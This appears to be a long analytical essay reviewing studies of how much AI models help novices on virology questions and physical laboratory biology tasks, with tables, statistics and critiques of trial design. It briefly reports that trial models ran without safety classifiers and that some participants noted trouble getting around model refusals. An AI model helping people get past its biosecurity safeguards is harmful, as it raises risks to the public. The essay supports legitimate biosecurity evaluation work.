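On the virology questions, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. On the pathogen questions, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. The largest gain came on a coding task about DNA fragments, where the average rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. On another coding task, everyone scored zero in both conditions.

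SecureBio's search filter helps to explain why novices without models did no better than random guessing on the virology questions. The gain from using models also appeared without all-or-nothing marking. When Zhang and colleagues counted how many statements a novice would have to add or remove to match the answer key, novices with models were closer to the key at every checkpoint.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets where the two were compared, including the virology questions (27.7% to 22.2%) and the pathogen questions (41.3% to 31.0%). Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (32.5% to 25.3%).

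These margins over the experts are less impressive than the gain over the internet-only condition. The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The samples were also small, with about two people attempting each virology question, or roughly 60 answers per condition. A score of 27.7% on 60 answers has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. It is safer to say that novices with models did about as well as specialists working quickly and alone than to say that they did better.

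Long-Form Virology was the only test on which models didn't raise scores. Participants averaged 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone received the main published paper on the method and had up to two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned the task from finding information into interpreting it. If so, models might also help less on the other tests when a beginner already has the right document. The researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the last exercise, but this affected both conditions, so it can't easily explain why models didn't help.

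### When the model does better alone

On the virology questions, the novices with models still fell well short of a good model by itself.

| Who answered the virology questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Virologists with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with models | 28% |
| o3 alone | 44% |
| Newer models alone | 55–61% |

The last row comes from Hindustan Times, which compares it with the 28% for assisted novices. The novices didn't have those newer models, so the comparison makes the loss look too large. o3, which the novices could use, is a fairer comparison, although its score covers all 322 questions and the novices saw only 60.

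One way to measure the loss is to ask how much of the model's possible contribution reached the final answers:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{novices with models} - \text{novices alone}}{\text{model alone} - \text{novices alone}} = \frac{27.7 - 5.1}{43.8 - 5.1} \approx 58\%$$

If o3 does about as well on those 60 questions as on the whole test, the novices would have scored about 16 points higher by pasting every question into o3 and copying its answers. A model's score therefore overstates what these novices could do with it even on the written test, before any lab work.

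The results on other tests were mixed.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 63.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

The last row only weakly supports Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that people add value on open-ended questions. The test had 18 questions, so the difference between 27.8% and 21.1% is about one right answer. A few participants had also found questions from the test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

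People often make a strong AI system's answers worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, gives the example of spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI system was right 73% of the time alone and 69% with a person, while people alone were right 55% of the time, so the teams kept 78% of the AI's advantage over people. The example comes from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams in those experiments tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but tended to improve on the person's results when the person was better. The experiments predate today's language models, however, and their results varied widely.

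The more recent *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found the opposite. People who answered questions in teams with AI models got 81.7% right, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on each team. On their own, they got just over a third right, and only 7.7% of their final team answers differed from both of the AI answers they saw. The teams may have done better because people can often recognise the right answer to a general question even if they couldn't have produced it. Novices have much less to go on when they judge an explanation of why a cell culture failed.

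### Where the novices lost marks

To study how people used the models, Zhang and colleagues had a language model label behaviours in the participants' written notes, such as asking for a direct answer or checking one. The percentages match counts out of 77, which is more than the number of participants, so the researchers probably counted each person once for every test they took. The ten people who took most of the tests would then dominate the figures. The notes also include only what people chose to mention.

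The choice of model explains only some of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a third of all messages, more than any other model. On its own, it scored 37.6% on the full virology test, about six points below o3 but still ten points above the novices' score.

Weak prompts probably lowered scores too. In about 80% of cases, participants asked a model for a direct answer at least once, for example by pasting in the question. Pasting in the whole question gives the model nearly the same task as when it is tested alone, except that the prompts in those tests included an instruction to find all the correct statements. One participant complained that a model looked for the best answers rather than all the possible ones, and another suspected that Claude had missed that a question could have several. That misunderstanding is enough to lose the mark. A third participant asked for a procedure and compared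 it with the options unaided, which left the hardest judgement to the novice.

There is better evidence that novices couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. In 52% of cases they expressed doubt about which model to believe, and in 83% they tried to verify what a model told them. But checking an answer often meant searching the internet, and novices with only the internet got just one virology question in 20 right. Novices were also far too confident. Across the tests, participants who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% of the time with only the internet.

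A novice who can't judge a model's answer may overrule a good one, and under strict marking a single wrong change loses all the marks. Suppose a model correctly picks the first, third and fifth statements in the food colouring question. A novice who remembers that some food colourings are oil-based might reject the third, which says that the dyes dissolve in salt water.

Very little of this would be enough to explain the result. Suppose that every question has seven statements and that a novice starts from o3's answer but changes one judgement in 16 at random. A fully correct answer survives unchanged with probability $(15/16)^7 \approx 0.64$, so the expected score is about

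$$43.8\% \times 0.64 \approx 28\%$$

This calculation leaves out the few wrong answers that a change would correct by chance. The novices may not have behaved this way, but by this calculation they could have followed the model's advice almost all the time and still lost 16 points.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits this explanation, but they don't say how strong the association was. It may not be causal, since people might defer more when several models agree, and those questions may be easier. The study's software logged participants' queries, so a direct test would compare the models' answers with the ones people submitted. That would show how often novices changed a right answer, how often they corrected a wrong one, and how often the model had given them a worse answer than it gives in a benchmark.

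Nobody measured fatigue, but the ten people who answered the non-coding questions had reason to be tired because they gave nearly 400 answers in total, and the notes contain signs of frustration. On most tests, however, scores with models rose as people spent longer on a question. A tired novice could also copy the model's answer, which would have raised the score on the virology questions.

Refusals seem to have had little effect. A model's refusal appears in the notes in about 25% of cases, but trouble getting around the safeguards appears in only 10%. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the safeguards hardly hindered people. An absence of complaints is weaker evidence for that than a count of blocked requests would have been.

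The most likely explanation for the loss seems to be that novices misjudged which answers to trust and wrote some bad prompts. If so, the loss could shrink even if the models don't improve, because people can learn to paste in the full question and keep the model's answer unchanged. Scale AI concludes in its summary that a model's capability alone doesn't determine the risk and that tests should involve more interaction with users.

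### Older models, hourly pay and no laboratory

The models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. Newer models score much higher alone, but we don't know how much of that improvement carries over to novices who use them. If novices still kept 58% of the possible gain, a model that scores 61% alone would bring them to about 38%. They might keep more of the gain if newer models make fewer convincing mistakes, or less if the explanations those models give for wrong answers are more persuasive.

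The ten people on the non-coding questions earned $28 an hour whether or not their answers were right. This gave them little reason to cheat by using a model in the internet-only condition, but also little reason to keep working on a hard question. Someone with a strong personal motive might try harder in either condition, so better incentives might increase the uplift or reduce it. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and those without models may have given up sooner because they expected to fail.

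According to Zhang and colleagues, how their results carry over to physical laboratories is "an urgent open question". Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a physical trial published the same month, found no statistically significant advantage from models on the most demanding measure. Copying a model's answer may also work less well at the bench, where beginners have to write their own prompts instead of pasting in a specialist's question.

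## The Active Site trial: novices at the bench with and without models

The largest public test of whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of their 153 participants to use models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

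These percentages represent four people and five people, and the group with models was slightly ahead on most of the smaller measures. Still, anyone who knew only the models' benchmark scores would probably have expected that group to do much better than the other.

### A goal, a laboratory and no protocol

The participants were adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They had five tasks.

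| Task | Goal |
|---|---|
| Pipetting | Measure out very small volumes of liquid accurately |
| Cell culture | Keep human cells alive and growing over several generations |
| Cloning | Assemble pieces of DNA into two specified constructs |
| Virus production | Make a harmless virus that carries a marker gene |
| RNA measurement | Work out how much of a certain RNA molecule a sample contains |

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production. They represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants did not have to combine them into a single project. The team chose low-risk materials throughout.

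Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment.

Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read online forums but not post on them or message anyone for help. Software blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

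The other group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Cloning Scenarios and the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39. Participants in both groups had four hours of training in how to use AI models before random assignment.

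Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together before the assessment. Knowing they had no model doesn't seem to have made people give up, since 64 members of each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

### Results by task

The table gives the share of people who succeeded, counting dropouts as failures. A ratio above 1 favours the group with models. The last column shows the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with each result.

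| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest. If models had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference.

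That last result calls for caution because the team tested only for a benefit, which makes the cut-off for statistical significance easier to reach, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. Still, a real benefit on this task seems more likely than not, because other figures also favor the model group. Half of that group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the other group, and successful participants with models typically needed three attempts rather than four.

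More than half of the novices managed cell culture with only the internet. This is surprising because cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, tacit knowledge that people usually acquire from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say the success rate was much higher than they had anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when deciding how many people to recruit. Their other planning assumptions were much further from the results.

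| Core task | Assumed: internet only | Assumed: with models | Actual: internet only | Actual: with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that models would help most with cloning, but it was the one task where the model group did worse. Much of the task was work a computer might be expected to do well, such as comparing DNA sequences and choosing the right fragments. According to Hong and colleagues, the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models sent their first request for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

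By then, the best models had already passed the expert baseline on the Cloning Scenarios. Models still fail most tasks on the later tests that require a complete design, and those tests would have been a better guide to this result. This is only one task, and the gap between 16% and 18% could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the large benefit that the multiple-choice scores might have suggested.

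### Further along, but not over the line

Most participants failed most of the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The model group was ahead on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary of the trial gives the count as 16 out of 17, probably because it divides the tasks differently.)

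Being ahead on 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than getting 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few strong participants can therefore put their group ahead on a whole run of steps. A statistical model that allows for this gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to AI models helped people get further.

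The team had also defined a milestone for each task, a partial success that comes fairly late in the work. In RNA measurement, 18% of people with models reached the milestone, compared with 9% of those without. In cloning the figures were 29% and 24%, and in virus production both were 13%.

The choice of threshold matters in physical tests too. In the virus production task, 14 people in the model group succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone, which measured something different and was apparently harder. After the trial ended, the team lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because the small volumes of material they had supplied made that target unrealistic. They did this before learning who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the threshold to favour either group.

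Whether it matters that the model group got further depends on what stopped people from finishing. If the eight-week limit stopped them, some of the people with models would have finished with more time. If the models' advice was good enough to get people started but wrong about the details, more time would have helped less. In cloning, the model group was ahead at every step until the one that required two entirely correct constructs.

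### What nine completions can show

The difference in completion of the core tasks wasn't statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a real benefit from models. If models doubled the odds of completing those tasks, the success rate would rise from 6.6% without them to 12.4% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17%.

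With five completions in the internet-only group, the model group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result. Two more completions would have put the model group ahead, but that lead would also have been weak evidence of a difference.

The trial was much better at detecting large effects. The team expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Low completion rates made it hard to tell 6% from 12%, but a rise to 27% would still have been detectable. If the true rate with models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, and the probability of four or fewer finishing would have been roughly one in a million.

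Models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices, or even a quarter of them, to do this work in eight weeks. Four of the 77 novices with models completed it, so the true rate with models is unlikely to be above about 13%. A modest benefit or harm from the models remains possible.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. Only those who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. If success at cloning and at virus production had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet-only group (18% × 12%), or fewer than two people, would have completed all three core tasks. Five people did, because those who succeeded at one difficult task were much more likely to succeed at the other.

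### The pooled estimate

The five tasks together provide far more information than the nine people who completed the core sequence. The two groups together recorded about 280 successes across the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined these results in a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions about how large an effect might be and updates them with the data. The model accounts for differences in skill between people and in difficulty between tasks. It also uses the effect on each task to help estimate the effects on the others.

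Access to AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range and an 85.5% chance that access gives any benefit. If 10% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 14% would succeed with models, with an interval of 7% to 26%.

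For the three core tasks together, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32, even though the raw ratio was 0.79. The method in effect treats the difference between four people and five as mostly noise and gives more weight to the better results on other tasks. This is reasonable if the five tasks have something in common, but less so if models help with cell culture and hinder cloning, because an average over the tasks would then describe neither effect.

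Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. It still seems the best single summary of the trial. They call the benefit "modest", which fits the central estimate, but the interval extends above two and a half times, and a benefit that large would matter a great deal in some settings. The trial can't exclude even larger benefits on individual tasks, since the intervals for virus production and RNA measurement both extend above three.

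*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares this result with the study in which novices answered written questions with a model's help, and concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The contrast is real but slightly smaller than the written study's fourfold gain suggests, because that figure is an odds ratio. The success rate was about 3.5 times as high.

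### How people used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words).

About 40% of the novices with access to models never uploaded an image. Most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test include an image, so the models' scores depended partly on a kind of evidence that many novices never provided. Without a photo of the dish, for example, a model can't tell whether cells look healthy. The 40% figure may be too high because the records from Anthropic's Claude did not include uploaded files, and some of these novices may have uploaded images only to Claude.

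Heavier model use did not predict success in cell culture, the only task where enough people succeeded for Hong and colleagues to check. The odds ratio was 1.39 for heavier use (interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (interval 0.59 to 1.52). They take this as evidence against the idea that more use of a model simply brings better results. But the intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable benefit, and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would make heavy use look less helpful than it is.

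A test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success much better. People who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Previous experience with biology made no detectable difference, perhaps because nobody in the trial had much.

In the exit survey, both groups most often named YouTube as a helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This comparison slightly understates how helpful people found the models, since they could divide their votes among several. Still, people with unlimited access to the best models available kept going back to videos. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching somebody do the work may convey sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does.

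Between the second week and the eighth, people who had models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the model users were not just having a worse time overall. Their disappointment could reflect bad advice or good advice that was hard to carry out. Later researchers reread the chat transcripts to investigate this question.

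### What people had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anybody had them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of all 77. The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

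| | Internet only | With models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. With so few people in each group, the differences between them are not statistically significant.

These forecasts are a rough measure of what informed people had concluded from benchmarks, since benchmark scores were the most prominent evidence of the models' skill in biology at the time. The measure is rough because forecasters could also draw on their own experience with models and laboratories. The median forecaster overestimated both how many novices would succeed without a model and how much a model would help, but only the second error is relevant to benchmarks.

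The trial clearly refutes the forecast of a 27% success rate. It is less decisive about the implied ratio of 2.3, which lies inside the confidence intervals for both the core tasks and the pooled estimate. The virologists' forecasts of how many novices would succeed were the furthest from the truth, but they imply that models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks. With only 17 virologists, this may be luck. Or it may be that people who know the work well overestimate beginners in general but judge realistically how much advice can help.

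Parry and colleagues also asked how the trial would affect forecasters' estimates of biological risk. The forecasters estimated the probability of an outbreak in 2028, started by people accidentally or deliberately, that kills at least 100,000 or causes a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%. They evidently thought that the trial measured something relevant to the risk, but that an outbreak would require much more than novices succeeding at these tasks.

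### Smaller studies

Hong and colleagues mention three other hands-on studies, including a pilot by Anthropic, that reported more encouraging results for the models. They describe such studies as having ten participants or fewer, covering a short period, or both.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make harmless *E. coli* bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Everyone could make two attempts.

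On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when participants had to grow the altered bacteria and switch on production. On the second attempt, one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the totals to four with the model and two without, although the paper at one point gives three for the group without it.

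If the model had no effect, a gap at least as favourable as the threefold difference on the first attempt would still arise about one time in four. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck. This probably reduced the difference between the groups, and it makes the success rates hard to compare with those in the Active Site trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift. A Los Alamos National Laboratory news item about the project, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), is less cautious and says that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills.

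The pilot's observations are more useful than its numerical results. In early tests, the team used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice because it assumed beginners would rather be shown what to do. People found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Written benchmarks don't penalise correct answers for being too long to use, or test whether a model has misidentified the machine a user is working with.

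Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because people without a model could mostly do it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete with the internet alone. The Active Site trial met that standard, but almost nobody could complete its core tasks with a model either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that people differ too much for significance tests to make sense in such studies, and that researchers should record in detail where people get stuck. The Active Site trial suggests that they are too pessimistic about significance tests, since it randomly assigned 153 people and did rule out some large effects. But its step-by-step records were more informative than its main result, which supports their recommendation to keep detailed records.

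The UK government's AI Security Institute is the most positive about what models can do for novices. According to Transformer's press report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. The institute also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

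The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that in late 2024 models first produced protocols that were judged accurate, and that laboratory work has since shown such protocols to be feasible. It also says that today's models are up to 90% better than human experts at giving troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments.

These findings conflict with the Active Site trial less than they seem to. The fivefold gain is in writing a feasible protocol, which is one that could work if a skilled person carried it out. Participants in the trial had to find a method and carry it out themselves. Some novices with models also succeeded at hard tasks in the trial, where four completed all three core tasks, but so did five without models.

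Still, the institute's results are a reason not to assume that the 1.4 figure holds in every setting. The benefit of a model probably depends on how much of the task is planning, how good the written instructions are, and whether someone is on hand when equipment behaves unexpectedly. The Active Site trial gave its participants unusually little to start with, which could have increased the value of a model because they had more to find out, or reduced it because more could go wrong that a model had no way to detect.

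### Would other participants have done better?

Critics of the trial often say that its participants didn't know how to use the models. Participants had four hours of general training, without examples from the tasks, which is little preparation for eight weeks of laboratory work, and many apparently never thought of sending a photograph. Hong and colleagues largely agree. They say the trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve, and they suggest more frequent training in future studies. They also say that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained people, and that both can be true. Which problem matters more depends on which users are the concern, and most people who turn to a chatbot have had no training.

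Motivation is harder to assess. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Somebody with a strong purpose of their own might work late into the night, but participants could use the models only during sessions and had to promise not to study at home. Still, there is little sign that they were unmotivated, since on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions, a total of nearly 150 hours. More determined people would also make better use of the internet, as well as the models, so stronger motivation wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between the groups.

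A more fundamental objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. A graduate student stuck on one unfamiliar technique can ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. If models become dangerous, they may first become so in the hands of people like that, and a trial with beginners would reveal the danger late. But there are far more beginners, and the fear that AI will open laboratory biology to untrained people is specifically about them.

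Hong and colleagues accept that expertise probably matters. They suggest it as one reason their results differ so much from reports of trained researchers working productively with AI, and they recommend that evaluators consider who the user is when interpreting any result. Active Site says the same method could be used with other groups, such as PhD students. That trial would be valuable, although people with advanced training differ so much in what they know that it would be harder to form two comparable groups. The trial could avoid this problem by having each person do one task with a model and a similar task without it.

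Other features of the design made the work easier than it would be in real life. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and the cloning task was simpler than most real cloning. The ban on asking other people for help made the work harder, but it applied to both groups and was the only way to be sure that any difference between them came from the models. For all these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

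The models used in the trial are also out of date. Since it began, the best score on the Virology Capabilities Test has risen from about 44% to 67%, and today's models can do much more with images and tools. No comparable hands-on trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published, although Active Site plans to repeat its trial. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Before the first trial, they had expected 27%.

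## Wrong advice or missing hand skill: the trial's transcripts read again

The poor results of the novices who had models in the Active Site trial have two common explanations. One is that laboratory work depends on hand skill, which text cannot teach, so even perfect advice would have left most of them stuck. The other is that the models' advice was wrong. Better chatbots will change little if the obstacle was hand skill, but if it was bad advice, a model that makes fewer mistakes could help novices a great deal, and the 2025 result may already be out of date.

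Success rates can't show whether wrong advice or poor hand skill caused a failure, because a failed sample looks much the same either way. The participants' chat logs and notebooks can, but finding the wrong advice in them means reading hundreds of pages. METR lists this among the open problems of running such trials.

To examine whether the problem was wrong advice or missing hand skill, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND analyzed the trial's transcripts and reconstructed the timeline of each participant's work. They published the analysis in November 2026.

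### The cloning task, recounted

They began with a part of the trial where they expected models to be especially useful. In the cloning task, participants had to make two specified DNA constructs from a bank of 17 fragments. Before handling any liquid, they had to work out the design, meaning which fragments would fit together and which method would join them. This step takes no hand skill, because the right design follows from the DNA sequences, which participants had.

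The trial's original records suggested that nearly everyone who started had solved the puzzle. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 produced both constructs. On these figures, 44 people had the right materials and still failed, which looks like strong evidence that hand skill was the obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right, so they could still have used a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see which fragments people had used in their last attempt before they gave up or ran out of time.

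| What happened in the cloning task | People | Share of the model group |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 | 35% |
| Used the right fragments with the wrong method | 4 | 5% |
| Had a workable design but failed | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

33 people used the right fragments, and 29 of them also used a suitable method. Of the 48 people who started the task and failed, 31 ended with a design that could not have worked, however skilled the person carrying it out.

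The recount also undermines Hong and colleagues' earlier finding that people with and without models requested the correct materials at similar rates. If a long list of fragments counts as correct, similar rates are weak evidence of whether the models helped people work out the design.

SecureBio was not neutral, since Mak, who worked on the analysis, also co-wrote the SecureBio essay that calls the tacit knowledge barrier a myth. However, the recount relies on notebook entries participants made at the time, which another team could check.

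### How many could do the hands-on work?

The original records imply that 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the hands-on part of cloning. The recount raises the success rate to 41% (12 of 29) by excluding people whose designs had already guaranteed failure.

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%", because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a workable design. If a share $x$ of them would have succeeded, the rate for everyone who started is

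$$\frac{12 + 31x}{60}$$

This gives 20% if none of them would have succeeded, 30% if a fifth would have, and 41% if they would have done as well as the 29. The true rate is probably below 41%, because the same people tended to succeed across the trial, and someone who can find the right fragments is probably also more careful at the bench. It would be above 41% only if the people with bad designs were more skilled at the bench than the people with good ones, which seems unlikely.

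Looking only at the last attempt could overstate either design failures or hands-on failures. Someone who used the right fragments in the fourth week, ruined the experiment through a handling error and then switched to the wrong fragments would count as a design failure. If someone found the right fragments only three days before the laboratory closed, they would count as a hands-on failure, even though the design had taken up most of their time.

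Hand skill may still have stopped many people. Seventeen had a workable design but failed, more than the 12 who succeeded. Some of those 17, though, may have had bad advice about a later step, or too little time. Success required two constructs with entirely correct sequences, each in sufficient quantity and purity. The task's milestone required only one construct, with a few errors allowed, and 22 people (29% of the model group) reached it. So at least 22 of the 60 who started could do the bench work well enough to make one nearly correct construct.

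### Did the models cause the wrong designs?

A participant's use of the wrong fragments doesn't prove that a model recommended them. The participant might have ignored good advice or asked a question that no model could answer, for example by leaving out the sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues expected the models to get this step right only if they had enough context.

The transcripts do suggest that the models were at fault, though. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed wrong sequences when they read the transcripts. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The problem seems to have been worse in cloning than elsewhere. According to Hong and colleagues, participants got usable step-by-step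 instructions for cell culture.

In the internet-only group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at cloning. If 41% of those with a workable design succeeded, as in the model group, then about 34 people had one, compared with 29 in the model group. This estimate is crude because the success rate could easily differ between the groups, but it gives no sign that models helped people find the design. Recounting the internet-only notebooks in the same way would be a much better test.

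This complicates one of the main arguments that chatbots are more dangerous than search engines. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio sees a "stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information synthesised and having to hunt for the pieces. The effort involved does differ, but in the cloning task the synthesised answer was often wrong, and people who had to hunt for the pieces succeeded about as often.

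Bad design advice could explain why models brought no benefit in cloning. If all 60 people who started had ended with a workable design, and 41% of them had carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded. That is 32% of the model group, or 1.8 times the internet-only rate. If the 31 people who had bad designs had succeeded at the bench at only half that rate, the total would have been about 18, or 24% of the group and 1.3 times the internet-only rate.

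Wrong advice about cloning explains much less of the trial's main result. To complete the core tasks, people also had to produce virus, and only 14 in the model group did. Perfect cloning advice could therefore have raised the number of completions from four to at most 14, unless faster cloning had left people more time for virus production. Fourteen completions would be 18% of the group, well short of the 27% that forecasters had expected.

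### Newer models and poor prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. They also report that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much less well. They conclude that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

The finding about prompts may matter more than the gain in accuracy. A beginner with a failed loaf might write only "my bread is flat, what now?" A weak model might reply that the oven was probably too cool, while a better one might reply with questions about how old the yeast was and how warm the water was. METR accepts that many people may be slow to learn how to use models well. If newer models give good answers even to careless questions, novices could get more out of them without learning to prompt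 better.

There are other reasons to expect fewer mistakes of this kind. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems built for biology, which make fewer errors when they analyse sequences. METR adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial that starts soon after a model's release can underestimate how much the model will eventually help people.

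Better answers to the questions in the transcripts do not show how participants would have performed with those answers. Participants' later questions depended on the model's earlier answers. After a better first answer, a participant might have asked a more useful second question, or might have stopped asking and misread the instructions. The participant would also have had to believe the better answer and carry it out.

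Comparisons between old and new models can also exaggerate progress if researchers use only questions that the old model got wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The second model will get 60% of the first model's missed questions right, so it will seem to have fixed most of the first model's mistakes, although it is no better. A fair comparison tests both models afresh on the same questions, including those the older model originally got right.

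### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The recount bears on an older argument about how far tacit knowledge keeps untrained people from doing dangerous biological work. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that it is a real barrier. Instructions for most techniques have been public for decades, she says, so finding them isn't the hard part. She compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. A protocol may include an instruction to handle a liquid gently, but how gently depends on the sample, the tool and how long the sample has been standing. Experienced workers also know the quirks of their equipment, such as an incubator that runs hot in warm weather.

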